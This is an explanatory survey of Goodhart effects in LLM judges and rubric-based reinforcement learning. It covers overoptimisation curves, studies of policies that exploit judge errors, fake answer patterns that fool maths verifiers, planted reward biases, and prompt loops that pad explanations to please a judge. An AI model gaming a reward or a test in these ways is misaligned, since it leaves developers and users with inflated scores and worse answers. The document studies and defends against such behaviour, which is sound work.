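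El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a score depends critically on the tail of the error distribution. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this classification to four outcomes. They consider only the responses that score above a cut-off and examine what happens as the cut-off rises.

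| Outcome | What happens as the cut-off rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Score and quality stay correlated, and average quality approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but average quality still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Average quality stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Average quality falls to its minimum |

If the judge's errors are normally distributed, the outcome is benign. The judge gets worse at ranking the best replies against one another, but raising the cut-off still improves average quality. If quality has a light tail, the error has a heavy tail, and the two are independent, the outcome is weak.

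Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which the worst responses tend to get the largest errors. This might happen if a bot invents precise details when it doesn't know the answer and the judge rewards precision. In their example, average quality falls to its minimum as the cut-off rises, which is the strong outcome. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter. So a shop would need to know which replies its judge overrates, as well as how heavy the tail is.

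Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong outcome is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. They reason that there is always some error, because no formula can fully capture what people want and training never satisfies the formula exactly. To avoid the strong outcome, they say, the error must have a thinner tail than the goal. They think this is unlikely, because human preferences are complicated and the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy ignores. They want a limit on optimisation because nobody can tell in advance where it will start to do harm.

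The argument shows that errors are unavoidable, but not that they have heavy tails. Having many sources of error isn't enough, because the sum of many small independent errors is close to normal. At least one source has to produce huge errors fairly often. The condition about thinner tails is also too strict, since selection kept improving quality in the calculation with 16 replies, where quality and error had exactly the same distribution. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions and that nobody can observe the relevant tails. That is a good reason to be cautious, but not a reason to expect either outcome by default.

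The result about unlimited errors also doesn't directly apply to a judge that scores from 0 to 100, since no error can exceed 100 points. It is more relevant to reward models, whose scores usually have no upper limit. But the quirk in the table added only 10 points and still made selection worse, so limiting scores offers little protection. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measuring how common heavy tails are in real applications, which would do more to settle the question than further theory.

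### The first measured curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Doing this with people would have taken a huge number of ratings, so they instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's responses against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

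They used two methods of optimisation. One was best-of-n, and the other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself so that its responses get higher scores. To measure how far each method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This compares how likely each response is under the new system and under the original one. It is the average, over the new system's responses, of the logarithm of that ratio. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

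KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing from 16 replies gives a KL of 1.8, and choosing from 60,000 gives 10.0. Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of the square root, d = √KL. The square root makes sense because the highest of n normal scores grows roughly in proportion to √(ln n), so steady progress shows up as a straight line. With R as the gain in gold score over the original model, the curves that fitted best were

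R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score R peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 replies. It reaches 0.99, about four fifths of that peak, with only 16 replies, and is back down to 1.16 with 60,000.

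The measured gold scores rose and then fell in this way, while the proxy scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and their gold-score curves bent down less. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

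Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because they would make true quality rise steadily with the score. Gao and colleagues think the fall is mostly extremal Goodhart, in which optimised responses become unlike those the proxy was trained on. They link regressional Goodhart to α, since ordinary noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score from the start.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with answers chosen by a small proxy.

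| Number of answers | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The software found the right answer among the first ten and later replaced it with a description of a tornado. Scores for a single question are noisy, so the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The example also shows a weakness in the method, because the gold model wrongly scored the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. The proxies had the same basic design as the gold model, and if they shared its errors, the measured curves would look better than curves based on human judgement.

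The KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' gold scores were much closer, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A small KL doesn't guarantee safety either. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe an earlier proof that, when rewards have heavy tails, there is always a system that stays close to the original and gets an enormous proxy score but a low true reward.

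### What later work confirmed

Newer experiments also support a rise and then a fall in quality, but the exact formulas are less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on preferences without building a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers, which is only a stand-in for human preference. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so the data don't show which formula is right.

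Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, and prove that no method can gain more than

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller of the two terms, weak selection limits the gain. When it is the larger, the limit comes from the data, and generating more candidates can't raise it. In this theory, a reward model trained on ten times as many comparisons can support a choice among roughly ten times as many responses.

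They tested the idea with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using up to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and found the n at which the gold score peaked. The peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak, compared with 57.1 per cent for direct proportion to M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so it is more certain that growth is slow than that it follows the square root. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40 per cent.

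The pattern also held when 34 per cent of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. But Aouad and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, treated a reward model's scores as the truth. They leave tests with human preferences and with training a language model to future work. The shop therefore can't take a safe value of n from either study. It could start with a small n, have people rate some of the chosen replies, and increase n only while the ratings improve.

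### Agreement across prompts and within a prompt

A judge can miss most of the possible gain even at n = 4, far below the levels where Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. In Landesberg's best-of-4 test, GPT-5 recovered only 21 per cent of that gain, although its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. It picked the best response 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing.

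The candidates were realistic in that none was obviously bad. Three came from Llama-3.3-70B, one of them with a different system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model), and the fourth from the larger Llama-405B. The reference labels were scores stored with the dataset. Landesberg describes these scores as proxies for true quality.

To see why the correlation was misleading, split each score into two parts: the average for its prompt, and the response's distance from that average. The overall correlation is then

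r = √(B_S × B_O) × r_between + √(W_S × W_O) × r_within.

B_S and B_O are the shares of variance between prompts for the judge's scores and the reference labels, and W_S and W_O are the shares within prompts. In Landesberg's data, 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 per cent of that in the labels was between prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.27, so the second term is √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, which contributes only about 0.06 to the overall correlation of 0.47. If GPT-5 had been no better than chance at ranking responses to the same prompt, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.41.

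Landesberg also tested five judges on about 500 of the prompts. The share of the gain recovered was close to the within-prompt correlation, which it should equal under the normal model at the start of this section.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
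| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Some judges are much better than others at selecting responses. Claude Sonnet 4 had a slightly higher overall correlation than GPT-4.1-mini but a lower one within prompts, so the overall correlation can rank judges in the wrong order for this use. The within-prompt correlation isn't a perfect guide either, since Claude still recovered slightly more of the gain. GPT-5.2's lead may reflect better judgement or just a closer match to whatever produced the labels.

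Easy comparisons can inflate a judge's results in another way. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to the candidates for each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the gain recovered rose from 21 to 67 per cent, even though the judge was no better at choosing among the four good candidates. Anyone who tests a judge on a mixture of good replies and nonsense will get similarly inflated results.

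Recalibrating the scores doesn't help much. Isotonic regression raised the five judges' overall correlations by about 23 per cent on average, but it left the share of the gain recovered almost unchanged. Reducing ties is more promising. GPT-5 gave its top score to more than one response on nearly every prompt, so the software usually picked at random among them. In a trial with 500 prompts, averaging five scores for each response cut the share of prompts with tied top scores from 99 to 29 per cent. But selection accuracy rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent, so many of the ties were broken in favour of a worse response.

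Asking the judge to compare two responses directly had mixed results. On 7,000 pairs, it raised the share of the gain recovered from 21 to 61 per cent. But when judges compared every pair among four candidates, they did worse than with single scores. The share fell from 26 to 12 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 80 to 69 per cent for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. GPT-5's 80 per cent with single scores is far above its 21 per cent in the main test, so these small trials don't reliably predict how well either method will do elsewhere.

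In the trial closest to the shop's situation, one model wrote all four responses to each prompt. The judge recovered only 2 per cent of the possible gain, despite a high overall correlation of 0.70. That 2 per cent figure is very uncertain because the trial used just 24 prompts. A shop can run a larger version of this test by having people rate all the candidate replies to a few hundred real questions, then comparing the judge's choices with the best reply and with a random one.

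## Training a model to raise its score

Best-of-n selection only picks among replies that the model already writes. Training changes the model, so a kind of reply that the judge overrates can become common even if the model rarely wrote it before. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to score higher without doing the task better.

### The training loop

Developers call the model in training the policy. In rubric-based training, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and a judge marks each response against a rubric for that prompt. Software then turns the marks into a reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

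R = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|.

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Σ₊ adds up the criteria with positive weights, which describe what a response should do, and Σ₋ adds up those with negative weights, which describe what it should avoid. The reward is always between 0 and 1.

Suppose the shop's rubric gives a weight of 5 to stating the 30-day limit, 3 to saying that the period starts on the day of purchase, and −2 to inventing a condition. A reply that states the limit, leaves out the starting day and invents nothing scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

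The studies in this section all train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, a response with a reward of 0.7 has an advantage of 2. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, then repeats the process with new responses.

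The reason a reply scored well does not affect this calculation. Suppose another reply also leaves out the starting day but mentions the customer's receipt, and the judge counts this as close enough. The reply gets a reward of 1.0, so training reinforces it as strongly as a reply that gave the starting day.

### Weak and strong training judges

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how much of a policy's progress comes from mistakes like this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model. A panel of three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked responses with the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training.

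Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but hadn't 25 steps before. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject the same 39, the rate is 39 per cent.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training | Growth in response length |
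|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% | 4.1 times |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% | 2.4 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | Stayed at 15–21% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | Stayed at 19–28% | 1.6 times |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores stayed close. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, scored higher with the panel, but their exploitation rates with GPT-4o-mini also started near 39 per cent in medicine and rose by about 25 points.

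This was hard to predict from the agreement figures. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10 per cent of all the medical criteria. But the judge's mistakes are concentrated among newly credited criteria, which are a small and unusual group.

Some of the rise in the exploitation rate may come from the judge's errors rather than from the model learning new ways to exploit it. When real improvement slows, a larger share of the newly credited criteria will be ones that flip back and forth between checkpoints, and a weak judge gets many of those wrong. This can't explain the whole rise, because GPT-4o-mini's reward kept climbing after the panel's score had stopped.

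Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316. These results are useful support because GPT-4.1 did the marking, not the training judge or the panel. However, GPT-4.1 is also a model, and the drop of 1.5 points comes from a single run.

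The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. The study compared each panel member's verdicts with those of medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as met or not met. It measured agreement using macro-F1, which weights accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and has a maximum of 100. In medicine, the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3.

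The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so when the panel rejects something that this judge credited, the panel may well be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues count only unanimous rejections and therefore call their exploitation rates lower bounds. But unanimous judges can share a mistake, so the rates of 15 to 28 per cent for the strong judge could be too high. The rise with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, is harder to dismiss because that judge also did clearly worse against the experts' labels.

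### Three kinds of judging error

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each case, without mentioning the subject matter, and sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples here apply these groups to the shop.

| Error | Share of cases | Example |
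|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The reply must state the limit and who pays the postage, but it states only the limit |
| The judge treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The reply must say that sale items are excluded, and the judge infers this from "some exceptions apply" |
| The judge matches too loosely | 29.4% | The reply must explain how to get a refund, but it explains how to get an exchange |

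GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from fundamental limits of marking with rubrics, not from the weaknesses of one model. This may be too strong, since they tested only two judges and used a single family of models to classify all the errors. The results do suggest some simple improvements. For example, splitting a criterion that requires two things into two criteria should remove many of the partial matches.

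### When the rubric leaves things out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse response if the rubric doesn't mention what is wrong with it. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the final version from the medical run that used the strong judge. The panel's three models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they didn't.

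In the comparison without a rubric, the panel also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. Overall quality fell more after training with the weak judge, by more than twice as much in medicine and about five times as much in science.

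A likely reason is that rubrics mostly list things to include. In a classification of about 13,000 criteria, those that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Criteria that check whether claims are true or whether something unwanted is absent carried only 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of truth and absence criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Responses became longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

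This kind of gap is hard to close because the shop can list the five facts a good reply about returns should contain, but it can't list every false or irrelevant thing a bot might add. If the rubric has no penalty for additions, adding ten more sentences can't lower a bot's score and may raise it.

The comparison without a rubric probably exaggerated the preference for the original model, because its instructions told the judges to count false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Conciseness was also one of the rated qualities. Some patients might prefer the more complete answer, but none were asked. A blind comparison by doctors would be much better evidence.

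The policy trained with the strong judge scored higher on HealthBench than the original model, but this doesn't establish that its answers were better, because HealthBench also uses rubrics, with 76 per cent of its weight on presence criteria. When the judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers to HealthBench questions too.

Most researchers studying rubric-based training measure "true quality" with another model, as Gao and colleagues did. This is a weakness because the results are then mostly about disagreements between automated scorers. In this case, the three panel models' verdict changed depending on whether the prompt contained a rubric.

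### Which flaw the policy exploits first

A developer with limited time needs to know which of a judge's known flaws matters most. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) argues that this depends both on how often a flaw fools the judge and on how often the policy writes responses that exploit it, because training can't reinforce a response that the policy never writes.

They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewards it is likely to earn in each training step:

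exposure = N × p × FPR,

where N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of the policy's responses that follow the pattern at the start, and FPR is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose the policy produces a pattern 3 per cent of the time, the judge accepts it 60 per cent of the time, and each step has 256 responses. The exposure is 0.03 × 0.6 × 256, or 4.6 rewards a step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90 per cent of the time but the policy produces only 1 per cent of the time has an exposure of 2.3. A test of the judge alone would rank the latter as the worse flaw, but the policy earns rewards from the former twice as fast.

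Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with seven different judges, which compared its answers with a reference solution. They studied 14 patterns of response that contain no real work but that some judges accept as correct. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers followed any of these patterns, and control runs that used a model without added patterns showed no exploitation. The researchers therefore added the patterns to a short round of fine-tuning before the main training. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the fine-tuning examples, and the researchers rotated these proportions so that every pattern was used at all three.

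A pattern counted as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that followed it and fooled the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. At least one pattern was exploited in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, the highest false acceptance rate in 6 and the highest starting frequency in 2.

The result is less one-sided than 12 against 6 suggests. The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned models, so they aren't 12 independent tests. In predicting which patterns a policy would exploit at all, exposure had an AUROC of 0.974 on the four main judges, but the false acceptance rate alone reached 0.937.

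Six further runs tested the idea more directly. Each added just two patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one and either the false acceptance rate or the starting frequency predicted the other. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six runs, and roughly when exploitation would begin.

The policy was also more likely to exploit the judge when it trained on hard prompts. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, it exploited a pattern when it trained on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. This is because GRPO gives an accepted response a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer of the others in its group. If the judge accepts only one of eight responses, that response has an advantage of about 2.5, but if it accepts six, each has an advantage of only about 0.5. On a hard problem, a fake answer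 may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. For the shop, this suggests that questions the bot usually gets wrong are the riskiest to train on with an imperfect judge.

Blocking one flaw gives little protection. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected a single pattern. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false acceptance rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run. In the other two they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, and it began to exploit a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original run. Exposure correctly predicted the outcome in three of the four runs. It is also of little use for predicting what happens later in training, because a pattern that the judge wrongly accepts more often can overtake the one the policy exploited first.

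These experiments have an advantage over the rubric studies because every problem had a whole-number answer, so a program could check correctness without relying on another model. But they cover only one very small policy, 300 training steps, known patterns and artificially raised frequencies. Larger models may find flaws that nobody has listed, and exposure can't rank a pattern that the developer hasn't thought of.

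A response that follows one of these patterns contains no real answer, whereas many flaws in rubric judges reward habits that can accompany a good answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied such habits by planting a known preference in the reward. One judge scored the response normally, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature, such as a particular word, a certain format or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health prompts, with one planted preference per run.

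The policy exploited the planted preference in six of the eight runs. Exploitation started soonest, within about 120 steps, when the feature had been about as common in good responses as in bad ones early in training. The policy took more than 450 steps to exploit self-praise, which had been much more common in bad responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature found in good responses spreads at first because training rewards those responses anyway. They think the policy rarely produced the feature in the two runs without exploitation, which fits Lyu and colleagues' account. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but both studies imply that a developer should test a judge on what the policy writes.

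### Using a stronger judge

A stronger judge is the most obvious remedy and the one with the best evidence. In the medical runs, it cut the exploitation rate from as much as 65 per cent to about 20 per cent, and most of the improvement on HealthBench lasted until the end of training.

The main drawback of a stronger judge is its price. The medical runs made five passes through about 12,500 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt each time, so the judge had to mark around a million responses. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, list Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 20 times the price of GPT-4o-mini per input token and 25 times per output token. They could afford the stronger model only for occasional checks.

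A developer can't pick the safer judge by accuracy alone. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version of it fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9 per cent compared with 93.3), but it accepted some fake answers far more often. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in one of three. Even a judge that applies its rubric perfectly can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

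### Stopping training early

If quality peaks in the middle of training, a developer can keep the checkpoint from the peak. Finding the peak is difficult because the training reward keeps rising after it. Marking every checkpoint with a panel of strong judges is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a signal that needs no judge.

To compute it, they show the policy the rubric along with the prompt and have it write ten responses. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric in view and without it. The gap is

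Δ = average of [ℓ(response | prompt) − ℓ(response | prompt and rubric)],

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If a typical response has an ℓ of −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, Δ is −0.3. A value near zero means that the policy already writes, without seeing the rubric, much as it would if it could see it. If training starts to teach the judge's mistakes instead of the rubric's content, the policy's ordinary responses should stop moving towards those it writes with the rubric, and Δ should level off or fall.

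In all four main runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, the training reward peaked at or near the end of the run, so it gave no signal to stop.

Early stopping gained little in these runs, though, because the panel's score mostly levelled off instead of collapsing. For the three sizes of policy trained on medicine with the weak judge, stopping at the highest Δ left the panel's score at most 0.13 per cent below its best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent below after training to the end.

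The gap also uses the rubric as its standard, so it can't measure what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, Δ kept improving until the last checkpoint, but that checkpoint lost to the original model on 78.4 per cent of prompts when the judges had no rubric. The method also requires the policy's token probabilities, which anyone who trains a model has.

In one check of the method, the original medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could read the rubric, higher than any trained version scored without it. A company that knows its criteria in advance might get better results by putting them in the bot's instructions than by training on them, at least where the same criteria apply to every question.

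### Dropping random criteria

Rubrics often repeat the same generic criteria, such as being well organised, across thousands of prompts. Once a policy finds a cheap way to satisfy one of these, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, it earns the reward at every step. Rubric dropout makes this less dependable by leaving out some criteria at random. The reward becomes

R = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ,

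where sₖ is 1 if the judge marks criterion k as met, wₖ is its weight, and mₖ is 1 if the software keeps the criterion at this step and 0 if it drops it. All responses to the same prompt face the same selection, because otherwise GRPO would be comparing scores from different rubrics.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical and science prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on separate question sets, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. Without dropout, the reference score of the largest medical model (8 billion parameters) peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising.

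| Subject | Criteria dropped | Highest score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the model trained with half of the criteria fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points without dropout. In medicine, dropping 60 per cent of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what makes a good answer.

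A developer who can find the peak would do better to stop training there than to use dropout. Without dropout, the science model scored 67.5 at its best, ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is more useful when the developer can't tell where the peak is. It adds no judge calls and takes one line of code, so there's little reason not to try it.

The evidence is thin, however, because nearly every setting has only one run. For the medical model with 4 billion parameters, dropping half of the criteria raised the late average from 23.2 to 26.2, which is the source of the paper's headline gain of 3 points on HealthBench-Hard. This was the only case with a repeat, and the second dropout run scored 23.1, so the gain disappeared. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing because it is larger, but it also comes from a single pair of runs.

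Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together. If three criteria all reward the same thing and the software drops each independently with a probability of 0.5, all three disappear only one time in eight. Dropping them as a block removes that reward half the time. This version scored higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point lead comes from the later run of each method in the repeated case. In the earlier runs, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

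### Repairing the rubric before training

Dropout does not fix the rubric's omissions. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method that tries to find them before training starts. (This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues who tested dropout.) One model writes a bad response that still meets every criterion, and another checks that the response has a serious defect. A third then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad response now fails and a reviewing model finds that the revision preserves the other valid criteria. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds.

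For example, a model's own rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only whether the answer was Paris. A response that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks until the repair added a check for that error. In the shop's case, the bad response might give the right time limit but invent a restocking fee.

On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 per cent for the original rubrics and 74.0 per cent for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7 per cent when the model described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad response. The rubrics hardly grew, so the improvement didn't come from adding criteria.

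The team then trained three small models with rubrics from each method and compared them on five measures. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons, but the size of the gain varied a lot. Qwen2.5-3B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 15.6 per cent to 24.3 with repaired rubrics and to 18.2 with unrepaired ones. Qwen3-4B's rose from 40.0 per cent to 42.4 with repaired rubrics and to 41.7 with unrepaired ones.

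These results are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. GPT-4.1 judged the trained models. The comparisons cover only finished models, so they don't show whether quality peaked and then fell during training. The team notes that RubricArmor led on every measure that corrects for length or style, which makes padding a less likely explanation for its lead.

Repair takes several model calls per round for every rubric, though developers only have to do it once. It also relies on a model to decide what counts as a defect, so that model's mistakes can end up in the rubric. Seven rounds of simulated cheating may also miss exploits that a policy finds over hundreds of training steps.

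### Detecting reward hacking during training

Some flaws will probably survive all of these measures, so developers also need to notice when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the prompts, responses, scores and rubrics logged at each training step, but not the separate scores from the normal judge and the planted preference. The agent compares early responses with late ones to look for a habit that has spread, then measures how common the habit is at different steps to narrow down when it began to rise sharply.

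They tested the agent on the six runs in which the policy had exploited the planted preference. The best version's estimates of when the exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general programming agent, was off by 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model behind it. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six cases. A steady increase in self-praise over 400 steps looks suspicious, even though a single response full of it may not.

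The starting points are rough because they depend on the thresholds Wang and colleagues set for the gap between the two scores and for how common the habit had become. For one run, different thresholds put the start anywhere from step 301 to step 443. All six runs contained reward hacking, so this comparison can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it. Planted preferences are also probably easier to spot than natural ones, because each run had only one, and it concerned a specific feature.

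Late detection can leave a policy worse than it was before training. The original Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted preference raised this to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The agent doesn't repair anything, so developers still have to work out what the judge was overrating, correct the judge or the rubric, and restart from a checkpoint saved before the habit spread.

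## Developers and agents that tune their work to the scorer

A score can become a target even if nobody trains a model on it. The shop's staff could edit the bot's instructions, run the judge on the new replies, and keep each edit that raises the score. After fifty rounds, the instructions may suit the judge better than they suit the customers. Software can run the same loop automatically. An agent taking a test may also find a way to pass without doing the task.

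### Prompts written for the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops commercially. Language models rewrote the prompts of agents that reviewed contracts and checked legal compliance, and the prompt of a judge that rated code. The software kept the versions that scored higher. Each of the ten test sets had between 9 and 100 cases.

In the compliance sets, an LLM judge compared each agent's explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge heavily weighted certain standard terms, and the software rewrote one agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

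The first figure may have been too low, because the judge had also failed a correct explanation for lacking a standard phrase. The comparison is also rough, because the two figures apparently come from different numbers of cases. The compliance sets all had fewer than 20 cases, so 23.1 per cent must be 3 out of 13, while 80.0 per cent must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15.

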